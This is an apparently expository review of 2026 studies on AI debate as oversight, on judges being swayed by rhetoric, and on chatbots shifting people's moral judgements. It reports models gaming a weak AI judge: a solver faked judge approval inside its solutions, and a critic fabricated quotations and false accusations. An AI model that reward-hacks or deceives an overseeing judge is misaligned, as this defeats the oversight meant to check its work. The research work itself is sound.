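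In one of the larger experiments, Kenton, Janzer and colleagues at Google DeepMind trained a version of Gemini 2.5 Flash to solve competition-style problems (*Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, 2026). Kenton was also the first author of the 2024 comparison of nine tasks. The judge was a weaker model, Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, which did not change during training. It voted eight times on each solution, and the solver's reward, r, was the share of votes in its favour. In the debate version, the model being trained also played a critic, which attacked the solution before the judge voted and received a reward of 1 − r. Neither reward used the answer key.

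Without a critic, the solver's reward kept rising while its accuracy peaked and then fell. By 30 per cent of the way through training, about 90 per cent of its solutions contained comments that impersonated the judge or the critic. The solver also adopted an authoritative tone, skipped steps, and declared problems flawed. Meanwhile, the judge's written assessments shrank from about 3,000 words to 500 and became more superficial. A human rater would probably notice fake approval written into a solution, so such blatant tricks are weak evidence of what convinces people.

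With a critic, the judge's verdicts stayed about as reliable as at the start, and the solver kept its accuracy. Its accuracy peaked at 74.7 per cent of problems solved, against 72.6 without a critic and 77.3 for a model trained directly on the answer key. The gain is small, and Kenton and colleagues care more that accuracy didn't collapse after the peak. Developers without an answer key can't see when accuracy peaks, so they can't stop training at the right moment.

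Two of the team's smaller experiments help explain how judges come to accept wrong answers. In one, the judge picked the better of two solutions, much as raters do in RLHF. The solver learned to exploit this judge faster than it did a judge that assessed one solution at a time, because the comparing judge was choosing on grounds other than correctness. In the other, the team trained on only a fifth of the problems. The solver's skill at persuading the judge carried over to new problems better than its mathematical skill did. The team's explanation is that a judge's weaknesses are much the same from one question to the next, while each problem needs its own mathematics.

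The study also tested whether knowing the truth helps a critic convey it. A critic rewarded for telling right solutions from wrong ones learned to do so reasonably well, but one rewarded for convincing the judge of the true verdict improved only slowly. The judge's verdicts may have been too inconsistent for the critic to learn from, or too hard to change.

Debate also gives the critic a reason to mislead. In early runs with no length limit, the critic wrote more and more and soon won almost every time, because the judge favoured long criticisms. Limits of 50 to 150 words fixed this, but also stopped the critic from explaining subtle errors fully. In the main version, the critic had instructions to be an honest broker and confirm correct solutions, but its reward encouraged the opposite, and by late in training it rarely conceded anything. A critic instructed to attack ended up behaving the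 same way.

When the team weakened the judge by sharply limiting how much it could reason, the critic made up quotations from the solution or falsely claimed that the solver had misread the question, and put its accusations in bold type and capitals. The judge was easily swayed. Letting the solver reply made the verdicts more reliable, though the solver also began using bold type, capitals and accusations. Kenton and colleagues think that unless designers restrict the players, debate training will teach them to exploit the judge.

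Kenton and colleagues describe an experiment by Wells and colleagues (2026) that also trained a solver and critic on mathematics with a weaker AI judge. The solver became more accurate, but the critic learned to win with spurious objections, and the judge's mistakes got worse as training went on. Kenton and colleagues say one important difference between the two experiments is the difficulty of the problems, since the model in the other experiment could already solve most of its easier set. On coding and logic questions, *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* reports that a critic helped only if it was better than the judge at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Most of the benefit came from the critic's opening position, and rebuttals made no difference.

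These results are encouraging for debate in mathematics, but not for every use of it. An opponent can stop a solver from drifting toward persuasive but wrong answers, provided the opponent knows more than the judge and someone restricts how it can win. On a value tradeoff, it's unclear what it would mean for the opponent to know more about which option is right. Kenton and colleagues warn that without an objective truth to check against, a judge may find it much harder to tell plausible arguments from sound ones.

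### Changing the rhetoric

Training changes a model's evidence, logic and style at once, so it's hard to say which of them persuaded the judge. In *AI Safety via Debate is Compromised by Cognitive Biases*, Liu, Rashkovan and colleagues (2026) came closer to isolating style by rewriting one side's speeches in a debate to include a rhetorical tactic and keeping nearly everything else the same.

The debates were about four short detective stories. In each, one AI debater accused the culprit. The other accused an innocent suspect, chosen because readers of the original puzzle had suspected that person most. Both debaters had the full story and were told not to invent facts. The judge read only the debate, in which each side gave three speeches, first describing the scene, then making its accusation, and finally replying to the other side.

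The researchers tried four tactics: anchoring, fallacies, jargon and length. Anchoring meant changing where earlier information appeared in the argument, to exploit people's tendency to give too much weight to whatever they hear first. The fallacies were seven common kinds of bad reasoning, such as attacking a distorted version of the other side's case or pretending that only two explanations are possible. Jargon meant technical or legal-sounding language that added nothing.

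Each of the four stories had one plain debate and 16 that used a tactic. There were four tactics, each with two versions for the side accusing the culprit and two for the side accusing the innocent suspect. This made 68 debates in total. After exclusions for careless reading, 369 people remained. Each judged one debate and earned a 50-cent bonus if they named the culprit.

### Why the tactic has to appear on both sides

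If researchers add a tactic only to the wrong side and judges' accuracy falls, they have shown that the tactic can persuade, but not whether it especially favours wrong answers or would help either side. If they add it to each side in turn and report only overall accuracy, they may miss the effect altogether.

Suppose judges name the culprit 50 per cent of the time in plain debates. Let t be the number of points by which the tactic raises support for the side accusing the culprit when that side uses it. Let f be the equivalent number for the side accusing the innocent suspect. Then:

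- the persuasive effect is (t + f)/2;
- the effect on average accuracy is (t − f)/2.

Suppose judges normally pick the correct side half the time, and a tactic raises the chance that they pick whichever side uses it by 10 percentage points. Judges are then right 60 per cent of the time when the correct side uses the tactic and 40 per cent when the wrong side does, so average accuracy stays at 50 per cent. If the tactic instead adds 15 points for the correct side and 5 for the wrong side, its average persuasive effect is still 10 points, but average accuracy rises to 55 per cent. A tactic like that, perhaps quoting the decisive clue, persuades partly by helping judges find the truth. Researchers need an answer key to measure the effect on accuracy, but not to measure the persuasive effect.

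Liu and colleagues estimated the persuasive effect with a logistic regression:

log(P/(1 − P)) = α + βX

P is the probability that the judge sides with the first speaker. X is 1 if the first speaker uses the tactic, −1 if the second speaker does, and 0 in a plain debate. α measures any general preference for the first speaker, and β measures the tactic's effect on the judge. If β is positive, judges are more likely to side with a speaker who uses the tactic. To express this effect in percentage points, the researchers calculated ½[σ(α + β) − σ(α − β)], where σ is the function also used in RLHF to turn reward gaps into probabilities.

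Judges chose the first speaker 67 per cent of the time when the first speaker used a tactic, and 50 per cent of the time when the second speaker did. Moving the tactic from one side to the other therefore changed the first speaker's support by 17 points, so the average shift towards the side with the tactic is half that. The regression estimate of this shift is 8.6 points (95 per cent interval 2.9 to 14.2, p = 0.002), which would raise a side's support from half the judges to nearly 59 per cent.

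### How much weight the 8.6 points can bear

The overall shift is unlikely to be chance, but the study can't say which tactics were responsible:

| Tactic | Estimated shift, points | 95% interval | p, before correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | 11.1 | −0.8 to 22.3 | 0.052 |
| Anchoring | 9.2 | −2.4 to 20.4 | 0.105 |
| Jargon | 7.2 | −3.9 to 17.8 | 0.201 |
| Fallacies | 7.1 | −3.9 to 18.0 | 0.201 |

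All four estimates are in the same direction, but none is statistically significant alone. Only about 80 people saw each tactic, and after a correction for running four tests, even the p-value for length rises to 0.209. The differences between the tactics could easily be due to chance. The longer speeches also included an extra reason, so judges who preferred them may have been responding to that reason rather than to the style.

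Liu and colleagues also screened the rewritten debates before showing them to people. They gave each one to six AI models and compared the models' verdicts with those on the plain version. They kept it only if at least one model moved towards the side using the tactic and none moved away. Otherwise they generated a new version. The 8.6 points therefore come from debates in which the tactic had already swayed a model, and unscreened jargon or long speeches would probably have less effect. This screening somewhat resembles RLHF, which also favours whatever sways an automatic judge. But the researchers told their arguers which tactics to use, so the study doesn't show that RLHF would produce those tactics.

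The experiment is also limited because the opponent never responded to the tactic. The researchers rewrote only the speeches of the side that used it and kept the opponent's speeches from the plain debate, so the opponent's rebuttal addressed an argument without the fallacy or the jargon. In a live debate, a good opponent could have pointed these out. The experiment shows that rhetoric can sway judges even when an opponent is present, but not whether it would still sway them after a direct reply.

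The judges' overall accuracy was also not far from guessing. They named the culprit 63 per cent of the time when the culprit's accuser spoke first and 41 per cent when the accuser spoke second. Rhetoric may have more influence on people who have little other basis for a decision. Liu and colleagues attribute the 22-point gap to an advantage for speaking first. If they are right, speaking first adds half that gap, or 11 points, on the scale used for the tactics, about the same as the estimate for length. However, the culprit's accuser always spoke first in two of the stories and always second in the other two, so the gap could also mean that the first two stories were easier.

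Few judges recognised the tactic being used. When asked after their verdicts, 30 per cent correctly said which side had used one, and 11 per cent named the tactic correctly. Judges who identified the side had chosen it 48 per cent of the time, compared with 63 per cent for the other judges. Recognising a tactic may help people discount it, but judges who had already rejected a side may have been readier to call it biased.

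The judges' written explanations are more encouraging, since they suggest that focusing on physical evidence may help. Of the 242 judges who gave one, those who concentrated on physical evidence were right 77 per cent of the time, against 46 per cent for those who wrote about other things, such as motive or opportunity. But the judges chose what to focus on, and better judges may just have been more likely to choose physical evidence. Telling a random half of the judges to look for it would test whether it helps, at least for questions where such evidence exists.

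## What changes when judges already hold a view?

In nine in ten of Michael and colleagues' debates, the judge began close to fifty-fifty. The debates were about unfamiliar science-fiction stories, and few people have an opinion about the plot of a story they don't know. But a rater who compares two answers about hospital spending will often favour one side before reading either. Two studies have tested judges who already held a view, using questions with known correct answers. They come closest to testing a value dispute while still letting researchers count mistakes.

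### Claims that people already argue about

Rahman and colleagues chose two subjects on which many people have strong opinions, COVID-19 and climate change. For the COVID-19 study, they sorted American judges into mainstream and sceptical groups by their beliefs on questions such as where the virus came from and whether vaccines and masks work. Each judge assessed several factual claims. GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, made all the arguments. It had no information about the judge's beliefs, so it couldn't tailor its case to them.

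Judges correctly judged about 70 per cent of the COVID-19 claims after a debate, some ten points more than after a consultancy. For climate claims, the advantage of debate was 4 points. The climate study assigned sides to the arguers differently, so the two results aren't quite comparable, and the subject matter may not explain the difference between them.

On the COVID-19 claims, debate's advantage over consultancy was 15.2 points for mainstream judges and 4.7 points for sceptical ones. The smaller advantage was not statistically significant. These data don't establish that debate mostly helps people who are already right, because the difference between the two groups could be due to chance (p = 0.13) and arose mostly in the consultancies, where mainstream judges did somewhat worse than sceptical ones. After debates, the two groups were about equally accurate.

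Mainstream judges may have done worse in consultancy because more of them started with correct views that they could be talked out of. After hearing a lone consultant, 22.9 per cent of them abandoned a correct view, compared with 8.6 per cent after a debate. This 14-point difference is nearly as large as debate's 15-point advantage, so debate seems to have helped these judges mainly by keeping them from abandoning correct views.

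Two AI models also labelled the arguers' tactics. Emotional appeals, personal stories and attempts to build rapport were rare. The most common tactic was presenting conflicting evidence, which the models found in about two-thirds of the debates and about half of the consultancies. Consultants defending a wrong answer did this less than those defending a right one (48 versus 56 per cent with mainstream judges) and appealed more often to critical thinking (23 versus 15 per cent). The misleading cases mostly looked like reasoning, so a judge watching for emotional manipulation would have found little.

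### Questions that few people know about

Carro and colleagues point out that the subjects people feel most strongly about often have no agreed answer, which makes accuracy hard to measure. Unlike Rahman's group, they used questions with checkable answers on which most people have only weak opinions. They chose ten scientific and technical developments, including nuclear fusion and images of black holes, and wrote ten specific questions about each.

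Judges first chose between two general statements about a development, one true and one false. They then chose between two specific statements that fitted the general ones. On supersonic aircraft, for example, the false general statement was that nobody has built one that flies reliably. Someone who believes this is likely to think that in the 1970s the United States only funded research into supersonic passenger flight. The true specific statement was that it banned such flights, which constrained an existing market. The debater defending the false specific statement argued, "You cannot ban something that doesn't functionally exist," which is a good argument for anyone who accepts the false premise.

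The researchers recruited about 690 people online and kept 507 responses. Most of those excluded had failed an attention check or rushed. Each person judged one session. Claude Opus 4.5, an Anthropic model, played all the arguers. Only judges in consultancy could ask questions.

In the main comparison, accuracy rose from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent among judges who read a debate (p = 0.028) and went from 51.3 to 48.8 per cent among those who dealt with a consultant. The debate group started ten points lower, so it had more mistakes to correct. The counts below, derived from the published percentages, therefore separate the judges who were wrong at the start from those who were right. The last column adds two more groups, who read a debate and gave a verdict in the same way before discussing it.

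| | Consultancy | Debate, main group | Debate, all three groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of judges | 80 | 92 | 324 |
| Right before | 51.3% | 41.3% | 48.5% |
| Right after | 48.8% | 57.6% | 58.6% |
| Started wrong, ended right | 16 of 39 (41%) | 19 of 54 (35%) | 58 of 167 (35%) |
| Started right, ended wrong | 18 of 41 (44%) | 4 of 38 (11%) | 25 of 157 (16%) |

### How much of the gain came from the low start?

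Some of the gain came from the main debate group's lower starting accuracy. If that group had started at 51.3 per cent, like the consultancy group, and its judges had changed their minds at the same rates, accuracy would have risen to about 63 per cent, a gain of 12 points instead of 16. The two further groups provide a check on this calculation, since both started near 50 per cent. One gained 11 points and the other 4. Across all three groups, the gain was 10 points, which is probably a better estimate of debate's effect than the headline 16.

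The low start can't explain the whole gain. If judges had simply guessed again after reading, their accuracy would have moved towards 50 per cent, but those who started right would have changed their minds about as often as those who started wrong. In the debate groups, judges who started wrong changed their minds more than twice as often. The main group's final accuracy of 57.6 per cent is too close to 50 to rule out guessing. In the larger sample of all 324 judges, accuracy was 58.6 per cent, which is clearly better than chance but still not high.

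The comparison between debate and consultancy is less secure. A significant change in one group and a non-significant change in another don't show that the two formats differ. A direct comparison gives a final accuracy gap of about 9 points, with p of about 0.25 on a simple test of the counts, or about 0.11 if all three debate groups are included. This is weak evidence on its own, but it fits a pattern, since Michael's, Khan's and Rahman's research groups each found a gap of about ten points.

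There is much stronger evidence that debate and consultancy differed in how often judges lost a correct answer. Consultants corrected judges who started wrong at least as often as debates did, but they also misled 44 per cent of those who started right, against 16 per cent for debates. That gap is very unlikely to be chance (p < 0.001), even allowing for the comparison having been chosen after seeing the results. As with the mainstream judges and COVID-19, an opponent helped mainly by stopping judges from abandoning a correct view.

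The consultancy figures also show how easily a capable model can persuade people who know little about a subject. If consultants defended each answer equally often, about 40 of the 80 judges heard a case against their first answer. 34 judges changed their minds. Unless many of them switched away from the answer their consultant defended, most of the judges who heard an opposing case were persuaded by it.

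### Did debate remove the effect of prior beliefs?

Debate reduced the effect of prior beliefs without removing it. In the main group, accuracy rose from 20.0 to 44.4 per cent among judges who held the false general belief, and from 61.7 to 70.2 per cent among those who held the true one. Neither increase was statistically significant on its own after correction for multiple tests. After reading the debate, judges with the false general belief were still wrong more often than right, and their accuracy was about 26 points lower than that of judges with the true one.

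These figures can't be compared directly with those from the COVID-19 study, where judges with mainstream beliefs benefited more, because the COVID-19 figures compare debate with consultancy and the figures above compare judges before and after a debate. When the Carro data are also used to compare debate with consultancy, debate's final advantage is 12 points for judges with the true general belief and 10 for those with the false one. Neither study gives good reason to think that debate works much better for one group than for the other.

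The researchers also tested whether a correction would carry over to a related question. Some judges read a debate about one aspect of a development and then answered a question about another. For example, they might read about the American ban on supersonic flights and then say whether an accident in 2000 involved a commercial flight or a test flight. They were right 58.4 per cent of the time, against 50.6 per cent on the first question. Carro and colleagues take this to suggest that the benefit transfers. It may, but 58.4 per cent was not significantly better than chance, and accuracy could be anywhere from 13 points lower to 15 points higher than with ordinary debate.

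Someone who has learned that supersonic airliners existed should be able to apply that fact to a new question, but someone who only found one debater more convincing may not.

### Confidence, votes and discussion

Judges who dealt with a consultant became much more confident without becoming more accurate. Their average confidence rose from 57 to 73 out of 100, while just under half of them ended up right. In the main debate group, confidence rose less, from 58 to 68. Rahman and colleagues likewise found that debate made judges' confidence match their accuracy more closely.

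Verdicts that judges were confident in after a debate were more often correct. Accuracy in a combined sample was 61.3 per cent overall, and 74.0 per cent among judges who were at least 75 per cent confident. Raising the threshold to 85 per cent barely improved accuracy and left only 27.6 per cent of the verdicts. Judges who had been unsure before the debate seemed to gain about four points more than confident ones, but this difference could easily be due to chance.

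Combining judges' votes produced the largest gains. The researchers formed 72 groups of three from people who had read the same debate but never met. The majority was right in 43.1 per cent of groups before the debate and 62.5 per cent afterwards. Giving more weight to confident judges raised the final figure to 65.3 per cent, which is only two more groups. Both gains were statistically significant (p = 0.028), but they come from regrouping existing verdicts, so they are not new evidence that debate works.

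Voting did not solve the problem of shared mistakes, because a vote tends to amplify whatever leaning the members share. After the debate, groups voted correctly 83.3 per cent of the time when most members held the true general belief, but only 41.7 per cent of the time when most held the false one.

Discussing a debate did not measurably improve judges' accuracy. In one experiment, groups of two to four judges who had read a debate discussed it in a chat room for three to ten minutes, with one of the researchers acting as a neutral coordinator. Of 127 judges, 80 had the correct answer before the discussion and 79 had it afterwards. Seven had switched away from the correct answer and six had switched to it. Among judges who held the false general belief, accuracy stayed at 48 per cent, while average confidence rose from 63 to 68.

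In another experiment, one person held the discussion with two AI models, each arguing for one of the answers, and did not know they were models. Accuracy rose from 54.3 to 57.1 per cent, but the change was not significant. These discussions were short and followed a debate that had already set out both sides, so the participants may have had little new to say.

### Panels of AI judges behaved differently

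AI judges that imitate people with various beliefs are cheaper than human judges, so developers might prefer them. Both studies tested such judges, and neither found a good substitute for people.

Rahman and colleagues gave AI judges the demographic details and COVID-19 beliefs of their human participants. After debates, these judges were right about 77 to 79 per cent of the time, more often than the people they were meant to imitate. But they agreed with the corresponding person's verdict on only about 66 per cent of claims, compared with the 61 per cent or so expected from two unrelated judges with the same levels of accuracy. Agreement was slightly higher, at about 68 per cent, when the AI judges weren't given the personal details. The AI judges were therefore better at judging the claims than at predicting a particular person's verdicts.

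In the other study, the researchers instructed AI judges to hold either the true or the false general belief. For Claude Sonnet 4, an older and weaker model than the debaters, reading a debate lowered accuracy among judges with the false belief from 13 to 8 per cent, whereas accuracy rose among people who held the false belief. Some other models with the false belief improved, most of all Gemini 2.5 Pro, which went from 4 to 20 per cent. The instructions asked the models to answer from the assigned viewpoint but also to revise it if the debate gave strong enough reasons. A model that kept its assigned view may have been following the first of these instructions, so its answers are weak evidence of how persuasive the debate was.

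The same caution applies to a result that seems to show that wrong views are more persuasive than right ones. In panels of three copies of Claude Sonnet 4, a minority judge with the true general belief gave up the correct answer during discussion 25.8 per cent of the time, while a minority judge with the false belief switched to the correct answer 17.7 per cent of the time. Panels of seven showed a similar difference.

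In panels that mixed several models and personas, the pattern reversed, and the minority with the false belief gave way more often. Carro and colleagues suggest that the identical judges may have held the false belief more firmly than the true one. The human discussions showed no similar pattern, with almost as many people moving towards the correct answer as away from it.

### What "corrected" means

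In these studies, a judge counts as corrected after switching from the answer marked wrong in the answer key to the one marked right, and as misled after switching the other way. These labels don't reflect why the judge switched. A COVID-19 sceptic who adopts the experts' verdict because one debater used more impressive jargon counts as corrected, just like one who understood the evidence.

The answer key also has to be right. Carro and colleagues took their true statements from specialist sources such as NASA, but they wrote the items themselves and did not have experts in each field check them. One item treats it as true that 3D printing has made it possible to fabricate human organs, which a well-informed judge might dispute, depending on what counts as an organ. If the key is wrong about that, some of the judges counted as misled were actually corrected. People can settle such a dispute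 by looking at what laboratories have made, so "misled" still has a clear meaning even when researchers apply it to the wrong judges.

Suppose the researchers had lost the answer key. They would still know that 23 of the 92 judges in the main debate group had changed their minds, compared with 34 of the 80 in consultancy, and that confidence had risen more in consultancy. On that evidence, consultancy would look more effective. They would need the key to see that 19 of the 23 changes after debate were corrections, while 18 of the 34 in consultancy were changes from a right answer to a wrong one.

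The researchers could still see which way the judges moved on each question, but not whether that direction was an improvement. If every answer in the key were reversed, the judges would still have read the same words, given the same verdicts and reported the same confidence. But the rise from 41.3 to 57.6 per cent would become a fall from 58.7 to 42.4, the 19 corrected judges would count as misled, and a confidence threshold that had selected the best verdicts would select the worst.

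This is why Carro and colleagues left subjective questions out of the experiment. They argue that such questions could show that a debate changes people's beliefs, but not that it improves their judgement, so the results wouldn't show whether debate gives developers better feedback for training honest models. They plan a separate study with other measures, such as bias and fairness. An earlier experiment by some of the same researchers used subjective questions, but it measured how persuasive the debaters were.

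In the hospital example, suppose a rater first prefers programme A, with a confidence of 60 out of 100, and after a debate prefers programme B, with a confidence of 70. She may have believed at first that B's patients would gain only five years each, until a debater quoted the correct figure of ten. In that case, the debater corrected a factual error, and anyone with the trial data can confirm the correct figure.

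She may instead have known all the figures from the start and changed her mind because a debater argued that ten years is long enough to raise a child. That argument may have reminded her of something she cares about and had overlooked, or it may have made her think of one family and forget how many more patients programme A would help. In each case, the experimenters would record the same two verdicts and confidence scores, and a reward model trained on her final choice would receive the same preference for B.

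## Can AI arguments move moral judgements in opposite directions?

AI arguments can move moral judgements in opposite directions for at least a couple of weeks. In the clearest experiment so far, people discussed moral dilemmas with a chatbot that defended either moral rules or good outcomes, and they ended up giving more weight to whichever one their chatbot had defended. The researchers assigned the chatbots at random, so existing differences between the groups are unlikely to explain the result.

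These dilemmas have no established correct answers, so researchers can measure how far people's judgements move and how long the change lasts, but can't check the judgements against the truth the way Rahman and colleagues did for claims about COVID-19.

### Two chatbots with opposite principles

Lyu, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality*, built two chatbots on GPT-4o. One argued from deontology, which bases morality on rules such as not harming people. The other argued from utilitarianism, which favours whatever produces the most well-being overall. In the first study, 124 people working alone judged whether the proposed action in each of 20 dilemmas was appropriate. A week later, they judged each dilemma again after discussing it with their assigned chatbot, for two or three exchanges on average. Two weeks after that, they judged all 20 again without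 help.

Lyu and colleagues used process dissociation, a method that Conway and Gawronski applied to moral dilemmas in 2013, to estimate separately how strongly people favour the rule against harm and how strongly they favour better outcomes. Counting verdicts alone would not show which had changed, because someone who refuses to harm one person to save several may feel strongly about the rule or may not care much about the several. In ten of the dilemmas, a harmful act would do more good than harm, so the rule and the outcome conflict. In the other ten, similar acts have less benefit, so they are wrong by both standards.

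The method treats each verdict as the result of two steps. With probability U, the person decides by outcomes. Otherwise, the person follows the rule against harm with probability D, and accepts the harm if neither principle takes hold. This gives:

- chance of rejecting the harm when the principles agree = U + (1 − U)D
- chance of rejecting the harm when they conflict = (1 − U)D

Subtracting the second line from the first gives U, and dividing the second line by 1 − U gives D. A person who rejects nine of the ten harmful acts when the principles agree and five of the ten when they conflict has a U of 0.4 and a D of about 0.83. Someone with a U of 1 has no D score, because 1 − U is zero. Lyu and colleagues dropped one such person from the first study and four from the second.

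The table gives the average scores in standard deviations, with zero as the average over the whole study.

| Chatbot | Inclination | Before | Just after discussion | Two weeks later |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rule-based | Rules (D) | −0.23 | 0.60 | 0.37 |
| Rule-based | Outcomes (U) | −0.18 | −0.34 | −0.33 |
| Utilitarian | Rules (D) | −0.25 | −0.30 | −0.15 |
| Utilitarian | Outcomes (U) | −0.24 | 0.60 | 0.44 |

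Just after the discussions, the gap between the two groups was 0.90 for rules and 0.98 for outcomes. These figures are Cohen's d, the difference between two averages divided by the spread of individual scores. With a d of 0.9, the average person in the higher group outscores about 82 per cent of the lower group. Two weeks later the gaps were 0.53 and 0.73. Lyu and colleagues call the decay slight, which seems an understatement for rules, where the gap shrank by about two-fifths.

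In each group, the inclination the chatbot argued for rose, and the other inclination did not change significantly. People can therefore come to care more about rules without caring less about outcomes, or the reverse.

Their verdicts can still move in opposite directions. Take an invented person with a U of 0.4 and a D of 0.6:

| | Rejects harm when the principles conflict | Rejects harm when they agree |
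|---|---|---|
| Before any discussion | 36% | 76% |
| After D rises to 0.8 | 48% | 88% |
| After U rises to 0.6 | 24% | 84% |

On dilemmas where the principles conflict, the rule-based chatbot would make this person more likely to reject the harm, and the utilitarian chatbot would make them less likely to do so. On the other dilemmas, both chatbots would make them more likely to reject it.

It is less clear whether people internalised the arguments. Lyu and colleagues argue that they did, because merely polite agreement would have disappeared within two weeks. But the third session used the same 20 dilemmas that people had discussed with the chatbot. New dilemmas would have been a better test, because somebody who remembered deciding that an act was wrong could give the same verdict again without having adopted any general principle.

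### From dilemmas to policies

Unlike the first study, the second asked people about something the chatbots had not discussed. Lyu and colleagues recruited 274 Americans and added a control group, which judged the dilemmas without a chatbot. The rule-based chatbot again raised concern for rules (d = 0.77 against the control group), but this time it also lowered concern for outcomes (d = −0.75). The utilitarian chatbot raised concern for outcomes (d = 0.67) and did not clearly change concern for rules. Only the utilitarian chatbot therefore repeated the first study's pattern, in which each chatbot raised one concern without changing the other.

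Everyone then used seven-point scales to rate 11 proposed policies, including legal euthanasia, compulsory organ donation, a ban on most private gun ownership, and the use of torture to interrogate terrorists. Lyu and colleagues report that the rule-based chatbot, by raising concern for rules, lowered agreement with ten of the policies and willingness to vote for each of the 11. They found no such effect for the utilitarian chatbot, which they had expected because people who care about consequences can still disagree about what a policy's consequences would be.

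These are indirect effects, which are weaker evidence than a simple difference between the groups. Each one is the chatbot's effect on concern for rules, multiplied by the difference in a policy's rating that goes with each extra point of that concern. For a policy of free choice on abortion, the indirect effect was −0.52 points. The chatbot group scored 0.63 higher than the control group on concern for rules, so each extra point of concern must go with a rating about 0.8 points lower. The researchers randomised the chatbots but couldn't randomise how much each person cared about rules. People who care more about rules may also be more religious, for example, and dislike the policy for that reason. An indirect effect can also appear when the groups' average ratings of a policy hardly differ, if the chatbot affects opinions in some other way that offsets it.

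The policies that lost support don't all belong to one political side. Lyu and colleagues suggest that people who worry about breaking moral rules would rather not act, and since every proposal was new, rejecting one meant changing nothing.

### A chatbot that pushed towards the middle

Lyu and colleagues randomly assigned the principle each person heard. In *Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (Teng, Zhong and colleagues, 2026), the direction in which the chatbot pushed each person instead depended on their first answers, which makes the results harder to interpret.

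The 53 participants, young adults recruited at the University of Hong Kong, rated eight short scenes from 1 (not immoral at all) to 9 (extremely immoral). In one scene a manager promotes a relative who performs poorly, and in another a teacher hits a pupil's hand with a ruler for falling asleep. After rating each scene, participants talked to a chatbot for five minutes and then rated the scene again. For four scenes, the chatbot discussed the scene and tried to change the rating. For the other four, it chatted about something harmless, such as whether the participant preferred cats or dogs.

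If the first rating was above 5, the persuasive chatbot tried to lower it by bringing up points such as the wrongdoer's motives, the pressure they were under, and whether the harm could be undone. If the rating was below 5, the chatbot tried to raise it by asking about foreseeable harm, the duties of the person's role, and who else might suffer. If the rating was exactly 5, the chatbot picked a direction at random. It was instructed never to reveal which direction it was arguing for.

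Average ratings moved in the direction the chatbot argued for. Among the 47 people who returned two weeks later, the average for scenes the chatbot had tried to excuse fell from 7.48 before the conversation to 6.98 just after it and 6.81 at the follow-up. Only 26 of them had also rated a scene low enough for the chatbot to argue for a stricter view, and their average for those scenes rose from 3.19 to 4.44 and then 4.67. Ratings of scenes that nobody discussed barely changed on average.

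Teng and colleagues emphasise that the same people became both stricter and more lenient, but they did so about different scenes, and almost always towards the middle of the scale. The experiment doesn't show that a chatbot could have raised someone's rating of the manager from 7 to 9, or moved the same judgement in either direction.

Ratings also tend to move towards the middle without any persuasion. Someone who gives a scene an 8 may have been in a harsh mood, and will probably rate it closer to their usual score next time. This regression to the mean moves ratings in the same direction as the chatbot does here. Averaging the ratings of all the undiscussed scenes doesn't rule it out, because high ratings drift down, low ratings drift up, and the two cancel out.

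The study's overall measure of persuasion has the same problem. For discussed scenes, Teng and colleagues divided the change in the intended direction by the first rating, so a fall from 8 to 6 scores +0.25 and a rise from 4 to 6 scores +0.5. For undiscussed scenes, they counted every fall as negative, so the same two changes score −0.25 and +0.5. Drift towards the middle would therefore make the chatbot look persuasive even if it had no effect. At two weeks, the average scores were 0.158 for discussed scenes and 0.030 for undiscussed ones (p = 0.043), and drift may account for some of that difference.

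To check for this danger, the researchers split the undiscussed scenes into those first rated above 5 and those first rated below 5. Neither group's ratings changed significantly during the five-minute conversation, while ratings of the discussed scenes moved significantly more in both directions. This is fairly good evidence of an immediate effect. However, no participant had a neutral discussion of a scene, so the effect may have come partly from thinking about the scene for five minutes.

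The check gives less support to the two-week effect. Between the second rating and the follow-up, ratings of undiscussed scenes that had started above 5 fell (p = 0.005), while ratings of the discussed scenes held roughly steady. Teng and colleagues take this steadiness as evidence that the persuasion lasted. But the undiscussed scenes were moving in the direction the chatbot had already pushed the discussed ones, so the gap between them was closing. A better test, which the paper doesn't report, would compare the change in discussed scenes from first rating to follow-up with the change in undiscussed scenes that started on the same side of the scale. The paper's claims that the effect lasted and grew stronger over two weeks are therefore doubtful.

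Choosing the direction by coin toss, regardless of the first rating, would have avoided most of this difficulty, because drift would then have affected both directions equally.

Teng and colleagues also conclude that participants didn't notice the attempt to influence them, because participants found the persuasive chatbot as likeable and convincing as the one that made small talk. Those ratings don't establish this, since a person can find a chatbot likeable and convincing while knowing that it is meant to change their mind.

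The conversations had a weaker effect on how much people wanted to punish the wrongdoers. There was a small overall shift just after the conversation, but it had disappeared two weeks later. People may change how wrong they think something is without changing what they think should happen to the person who did it.

### Counterarguments to trolley verdicts

Tamura, Ishibashi and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults*, also chose each argument to oppose the person's first answer. They used two versions of the trolley problem, in which a runaway trolley is about to kill five people. In the switch version, someone can divert it onto a track where it will kill one person instead. In the footbridge version, the only way to stop it is to push a man off a bridge into its path.

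The participants were 56 adults aged 19 to 28 and 74 aged 65 to 83. They rated each action from 1 (definitely inappropriate) to 6 (definitely appropriate). An experimenter then reminded them of their answer and played a recording of ChatGPT writing a case for the opposite view, from five perspectives. Participants read the case aloud and rated the action again.

About 32 per cent reversed their verdict on the switch and 37 per cent on the footbridge. Any move across the midpoint counts as a reversal, including one from "somewhat inappropriate" to "somewhat appropriate". Even so, at least 13 people went from rejecting the push to approving it, since 48 reversed their verdict on the footbridge and only 35 had approved of pushing the man at first.

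It is hard to tell how much of this the arguments caused. Every participant received a counterargument, so the study can't show how many would have changed their answers if simply asked twice. No one received the same argument from a person, so the results don't show whether ChatGPT was especially persuasive. Tamura and colleagues compare the reversal rate with earlier findings that people give others' advice a weight of only 20 to 30 per cent. This comparison doesn't work well because the reversal rate is the share of people who changed sides, while the earlier figure is how much weight each person gives to advice.

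Older participants reversed their judgements more often than younger ones, with 39 per cent against 23 per cent doing so on the switch dilemma and 41 per cent against 32 per cent on the footbridge, though the overall difference could be due to chance (p = 0.08). On the switch dilemma, older participants also changed their ratings by significantly more than younger ones. Most of the older group had never used a chatbot, while most of the younger group had, so age may not be the reason.

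People who found a dilemma difficult were more likely to reverse their judgement, as were those who lacked confidence in their verdict on the switch. General trust in AI and experience with chatbots did not significantly predict reversals.

Tamura and colleagues also mention a theory that dilemma verdicts depend partly on a general preference for not acting, as well as on norms and consequences. This could affect how to read Lyu's results, because following the rule in Lyu's dilemmas always means rejecting the proposed action. If the chatbot had only made someone more reluctant to approve anything, that person would also score higher on concern for rules, and might well oppose 11 new policies.

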